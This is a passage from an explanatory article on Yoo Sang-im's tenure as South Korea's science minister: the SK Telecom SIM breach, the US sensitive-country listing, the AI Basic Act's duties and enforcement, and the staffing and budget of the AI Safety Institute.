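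Yoo tried to calm the alarm in a television interview on 16 March. He said that Korean institutes had about 12 billion won ($8.25 million) of joint research with the department's laboratories. The listing would not cancel any of it but would cause inconvenience, such as having to report activities 45 days in advance, he said, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Rival parties play blame game* (2025). Yoo had been a postdoctoral researcher at one of the department's laboratories, Ames.

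American officials gave much the same assurance. The acting ambassador, Joseph Yun, called the listing "not a big deal" and suggested that the cause was mishandling of sensitive information at the laboratories. Korean researchers still expected more trouble getting information and visiting laboratories, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US show divergence on 'sensitive country' label* (2025). The sum Yoo gave for joint projects is tiny beside a research budget of nearly 30 trillion won, but it leaves out informal contacts and any project that scientists might now decide not to start.

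Some commentators attributed the listing to Korean politicians' talk of building nuclear weapons, others to a dispute over reactor technology with the American company Westinghouse. The foreign ministry said Washington had confirmed a security reason unrelated to Korean foreign policy. On 24 March Cho told the Assembly that the Department of Energy had described the decision as part of a review of technology security, prompted by new technologies, according to The Korea Times' *DOE's 'sensitive country' listing related to technology security review* (2025).

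The government tried and failed to get South Korea off the list before the designation took effect on 15 April. Hours before the deadline, the foreign, industry and science ministries said in a joint statement that talks were continuing and would take more time (The Korea Times, 2025). They repeated that the designation would not harm joint research.

### The SK Telecom breach

In April 2025 hackers stole SIM data covering practically every customer of SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator. A SIM is the chip that identifies a subscriber to the network, and criminals who copy one may be able to receive the owner's calls and security codes. Many customers wanted to leave, but those under contract faced a termination fee. Yoo's ministry had to judge whether SK Telecom was at fault, because the company's terms of service allowed customers to leave without paying the fee if it was.

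On 30 April Yoo answered questions about the breach before two Assembly committees. One lawmaker asked whether the ministry could do much when its largest possible fine was 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Yoo replied that SK Telecom would lose several trillion won from departing customers and a falling share price, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and ICT Responds to Criticism of Low SKT Fine*. He may have been right, but this did not answer the question about the ministry's powers. He told the other committee that he had asked three law firms that morning for legal opinions on the fees.

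By 9 May he had four opinions but had read only summaries, and he said they were not clear. He put off deciding whether to waive the fees until a joint team of officials and private experts finished its investigation, which he expected around the end of June. He said the ministry had to be careful because a waiver "could be a matter of survival" for SK Telecom. He had already made the company stop signing up new customers because it didn't have enough replacement SIMs for existing ones. Replacing every SIM would take 25 million chips and three to four months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Yoo Sangim*.

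At the same briefing, Yoo said investigators had found 12 types of malware and nothing unusual. Ten days later the count was 23, and the team said handset identification numbers and personal information might have leaked too. That afternoon, lawmakers from the Democratic Party and the smaller Cho Kuk Innovation Party accused the ministry of a "serious dereliction of duty" and called on Yoo to resign immediately, as The Asia Business Daily's *Democratic and Innovation Parties* reported, but he stayed in office.

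Investigators blamed SK Telecom in their final report, released on 4 July, close to the date Yoo had given. The hackers had first got in on 6 August 2021, three years before he took office. The company had stored passwords and authentication keys unencrypted. In February 2022 it found a server behaving abnormally but did not report the incident, and it checked only one of six logs that could have exposed the intruders. By the time of the report, investigators had found 33 types of malware on 28 servers.

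The ministry's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, announced that customers could cancel without paying termination fees, and SK Telecom agreed within hours to waive them for anyone cancelling between 19 April and 14 July, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025).

The outcome lends some support to Yoo's caution, because the case for a waiver depended on evidence of negligence that the ministry did not have in April. But customers spent more than two months not knowing whether leaving would cost them money, and his reassurance about the malware was premature. Ryu said the team had found no sign of SIM cloning and thought further harm unlikely, but he could not rule out that handset numbers had leaked during two and a half years for which no logs existed.

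### Replacement under a new president

Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidential election on 3 June 2025 and took office the next day, with Yoon's ministers still in their posts. Yoo served under Lee for about six weeks. He was unlikely to stay longer because lawmakers from Lee's party had demanded his resignation in May.

On 23 June Lee nominated Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory. *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership* (Ahn, 2025) reports that the president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said Bae would help make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, told Ahn that the country now needed a minister with real experience of building AI, not "a generalist or bureaucrat". A year earlier, Yoo had argued nearly the opposite, saying that expertise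 in one field equips a minister to judge others.

Science policy also changed direction after Yoon's time, mainly in AI, basic research and training, according to *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026), the Japan Science and Technology Agency's review of the Lee government's plans.

The Assembly raised little objection to Bae, who took over on 17 July, the first of Lee's ministers to complete the process. Yoo had stayed in office until the day before, so he left because the government changed, not because he resigned over martial law or the SK Telecom breach. He was 65, the usual retirement age for Korean professors, so a return to his old professorship is unlikely. It is unclear whether he has taken another post.

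## What did he say and do about AI as minister?

Yoo treated AI chiefly as an industry in which South Korea had to catch up, and he wanted to regulate it as little as possible. While he was minister, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the country's framework law on AI, and the government opened an AI Safety Institute. But legislators had drafted the Act, and his predecessor had announced the institute. Yoo himself mainly pressed for the Act's passage and assured companies that the ministry would enforce it gently.

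### Industry first

In his inaugural speech on 16 August 2024, Yoo grouped AI with semiconductors as one of three "game-changer" fields, alongside advanced biotechnology and quantum technology. He promised better AI services, stronger infrastructure and "regulatory innovation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *What is Minister Yusang-im's Mission at the Ministry of Science and ICT?*

He then outlined a National AI Strategy at the first meeting of the presidential AI committee, according to South Korea's presidential office. A ministry statement that September, summarised by MLex (2024), set three goals: a place among the world's top three AI countries by 2027, a safety institute by the end of November, and an AI law by the end of the year. The government met both 2024 deadlines. The ranking goal was much harder. Oh cites a 2024 Tortoise Media index that placed South Korea sixth, with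 27.3 points against 53.9 for China and 100 for the United States.

Yoo spoke about AI most often in December 2024, as the Act neared its final vote. On 11 December he attended a forum in Seoul where Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that AI development needs an open-source platform. Yoo was noncommittal, calling open source "one option". He said the government's job was to give the private sector a foundation and, above all, to set up computing infrastructure quickly so that researchers could work on new software and algorithms (The Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim* (2024)).

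At an awards ceremony on 19 December, he said the Act would balance industry growth with a foundation of trust. Nearly all the policies he then listed were about growth: more computing capacity, tax cuts, large investment funds and wider use of AI to create demand. He also promised to work with other countries on safety research, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[AAA2024] Minister Yusangim* (2024).

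Four days later he told reporters that the ministry would keep regulation to a minimum when writing the Act's detailed rules. He hoped the law would become a global standard, since the United States and Japan did not yet have such a law. He said South Korea could rank first in the world in AI law if its rules were "neither excessive nor insufficient" (The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Yusangim of MSIT*).

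In these reported remarks, Yoo spoke of risk only in general terms, such as trust and safety. He did not mention AI escaping human control or deepfakes. The only harm he described in any detail was to companies, from malicious complaints filed with the regulator. His predecessor, Lee Jong-ho, was more specific in May 2024. *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) reports that Lee named deepfakes and spoke of "our anxiety over associated risks to our society".

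Newspapers shorten speeches, so Yoo may have said more than they reported. His ministry certainly recognised the larger danger, loss of control, because it told the new institute to study that as well as misuse.

### Whose law was it?

Work on the AI Basic Act began more than four years before Yoo took it up. A legislator first proposed such a bill in July 2020, and the ministry was already urging the Assembly to pass one in April 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*. At his hearing that August, Yoo did not know that a committee had approved an earlier version.

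The text that passed merged 19 bills. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), five came from the ruling People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two from legislators on both sides. The Assembly's science committee approved the merged bill on 26 November 2024, a week before Yoon declared martial law.

The crisis then threatened to delay the bill. On 11 December Yoo said it "needs to be passed quickly for the country" and asked for support. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December and the full Assembly on 26 December. Yoo called this "not the end but the beginning" and promised to move fast on the detailed rules and computing infrastructure (The Asia Business Daily's *Not the End but the Beginning*). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, six months after he left office.

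No provision of the Act is known to be Yoo's own idea. He influenced how the ministry would interpret the law, and the ministry kept his preference for minimum regulation after he left office.

### What the Act requires

Much of the Act promotes AI. According to the headings published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the current text has 17 articles on developing the technology and the industry, including training data, data centres and start-ups, and six on companies' duties. The science minister must also draw up a national AI plan every three years.

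Among ordinary products, the heaviest duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. A system qualifies only if it belongs to a field listed in the law and its risk is serious enough. Typical cases are loan and insurance decisions, hiring and medicine, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) explains in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. Before launch, a company has to work out whether its system qualifies, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If the system qualifies, the company needs a risk management plan, ways to explain the system's results, user safeguards, human oversight and records of all this.

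The labelling rules affect far more companies. Anyone who offers a product that uses high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance. Generated content needs a label, and realistic fake images, video and sound need a clearer one. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, says that a logo or on-screen notice may be enough inside a chatbot or a game, but that the ministry expects clearer labels on content that users can download or share.

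Developers of the most powerful systems have separate safety duties to identify, assess and reduce risks. The criteria for these systems include training that used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on basic rights.

The ministry can investigate companies, order them to correct violations and suspend a dangerous service. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $21,000), the same maximum that a lawmaker later told Yoo was too low to matter in the SK Telecom case. According to the American law firm Cooley (2026), a company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative in South Korea where the law requires one, disobeying a corrective order, or refusing an inspection. Neglecting the high-impact duties is not on that list, so a company that ignores them risks a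 fine only if it then disobeys an order to comply.

### The objections, and how he answered them

The sharpest exchange over people's rights came in the Judiciary Committee on 17 December 2024, two weeks after martial law. The Act exempts AI for defence or national security and lets a presidential decree define what that covers. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party feared the decree could exempt almost anything. He said someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the recent "insurrection", and asked whether AI could be used to do the same. He wanted the Act to treat defence AI as high-impact.

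According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, Yoo replied that this was a basic law and that the Assembly could pass separate legislation on defence if necessary. That is reasonable for a framework law, but it left the gap in defence open. Nearly two years later, in November 2026, the government was still only planning a defence law.

At the same meeting, a culture ministry official asked for a rule requiring generative AI developers to disclose a list of their training data. Yoo said that Han Duck-soo, the acting president, had settled the matter that morning and that the official had not gone through the proper hierarchy. He did not discuss the merits of the proposal.

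Industry objected most to Article 40, which lets the ministry investigate a company after a mere complaint or report. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party criticised the merged bill for containing powers that were not in the original bills. On 23 December Yoo answered that many complaints are malicious and that investigating every one could seriously damage companies, "so we will not do that". He was promising restraint in how the ministry used the power, but the article stayed in the law.

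It therefore came up again on 25 February 2025, at an Assembly hearing on AI. Park Seong-ho, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked the ministry to take care not to infringe companies' rights. He wanted the promotional parts of the Act to start first and the regulatory parts to follow two or three years later, with wider exemptions from labelling. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, said the main problem was uncertainty over terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" (The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*).

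In April, Yoo repeated his general answer that the government would keep regulation to a minimum, according to the International Trade Administration (2025). But the definitions companies were asking about depended on an enforcement decree, which the ministry had hoped to publish in the first half of 2025. In late December, a month before the Act took effect, the ministry, by then led by Yoo's successor, Bae Kyung-hoon, had still not finalised the decree.

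### The law in late 2026

Bae's ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, as Yoo Choonsik (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. But for at least the first year, it is generally putting off investigations and fines except after serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. The ministry's stated aim is an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to ministry documents quoted in an analysis published by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Industry has so far got about half of the two or three years Park Seong-ho had asked for.

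Companies have been trying to find out what the rules mean. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system counts as high-impact, according to Jo Byeo-ri (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. One source of confusion is that ministry guidelines allow machine-readable marks in place of visible ones, but still require a company that uses them to notify the user at least once, in text or speech, which removes much of the benefit of an invisible mark.

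The confusion over high-impact AI is more serious, because it can leave people unprotected. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports an example from the lawyer Kang Ji-won, in which a bank builds its own AI to assess loan applications. Because the bank gives customers loans but not access to the AI, it could argue that it does not "provide" AI and has no duties under the Act. Applicants might then never learn that AI was used to assess them, which would make the result hard to challenge. Kang said the law should rule this argument out, but did not claim that it exempts such a bank.

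Business groups want the boundary moved the other way. In October the country's main business federation asked for 19 changes to the Act and complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers (Park Dong-hae, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). The two positions are compatible if the rules depend on who is affected. Software that refuses loans is "internal" in the same way as software that summarises memos, but it can prevent a member of the public from getting a mortgage.

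Legislators also want different changes to the AI Basic Act. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. A third would drop the labelling requirement for simple edits such as colour correction, and a fourth would add AI that assigns or manages workers to the high-impact category.

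On 6 November 2026 the presidential committee, now the National AI Strategy Committee, decided that ministries should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones. Defence and national security are the main exception. The committee prefers clearer standards to new duties for companies, according to Kim Dong-won's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026). Yoo would probably have agreed with most of this.

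### The AI Safety Institute

The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory, as Lee Jong-ho had said in May it would be. It has three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. The AI Basic Act gave it a legal basis a month after it opened.

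Its first director was Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. He sorted the risks of AI into technical limits, such as bias and false answers; human misuse, such as deepfakes and hacking; and loss of control, including superintelligence and AI that copies itself. His early plans included safety evaluations related to deepfakes, for which the institute already had a budget, and a project with Japan and Singapore on why AI gives different answers to the same question in different languages.

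Kim described the institute as a body that helps Korean companies reduce risks that might hold them back abroad, "rather than working as a regulatory body", according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). He had already talked to European officials about ways to exempt Korean companies from some European rules if they complied with Korean ones. A consortium of 24 companies, universities and institutes, including Naver, Kakao and KT, joined on the opening day.

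Yoo's reported comments on the institute are brief. In his speech on 19 December, he presented it as the centre of safety research with other major countries. Ryu Kwang-jun, head of the ministry's science and technology innovation office, was the senior ministry official named among the guests at the opening (The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*).

The institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI and plans for about 30. Britain's equivalent had around 130 (The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*). Two years later, in September 2026, only six of its staff carried out technical evaluations, its central technical task, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, and it had a smaller budget and less computing power than its counterparts in those countries and Japan (이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작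 '6명'* (2026)).

The ministry's spending plans for 2027 suggest that this will not change quickly. They allocate more than 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won to safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, according to Park Jong-jin (2026) in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Yoo's successors made these plans, but the priorities are in the same order he set out in December 2024.

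Kim, who was still director in November 2026, told Kim Dong-won in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026) that the risks of AI were only beginning and that people needed somewhere to take new worries about it. Loss of control, which Yoo barely mentioned in his speeches, has become a higher priority. One of the task forces that the presidential committee approved that month deals with superintelligence and has until June 2027 to find ten ways to strengthen the national AI plan.

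### Chips and computing power

Yoo raised computing capacity more often than any other AI policy. On 11, 19 and 26 December 2024, he said the state should provide it quickly so that companies and researchers could get on with their work.

The largest purchase linked to his ministry in this period was 13,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. The OECD puts the cost at about 1.46 trillion won (around $1.1 billion) and says that three cloud companies, including Naver Cloud and NHN Cloud, share the chips. If each GPU performed a quadrillion useful operations a second, all 13,000 together would need about three months to reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Few Korean developers were therefore likely to face the Act's safety duties for the largest models soon.

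The ministry for small businesses, rather than Yoo's, ran one of the state's computing schemes. From June 2025 it offered 264 advanced GPUs free of charge, 64 for manufacturing projects and 200 for start-ups.

To justify the hurry, he told the Assembly at the February 2025 hearing that South Korea was more than a year behind the United States in AI and also behind Europe. By the ministry's figures, South Korea was 1.3 years behind the United States, Europe 1.0 and China 0.9. But those figures came from a survey in March 2024, ten months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The figure for China was probably out of date by the time Yoo used them.

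Much of the building was left to Bae, who promised in his inaugural speech on 17 July 2025 to expand AI infrastructure quickly (MLex's *New South Korea science minister vows prompt action to bolster AI capabilities* (2025)). By November 2026 he was describing large-scale computing resources and Korean AI chips and models as things the country already had and could build on.
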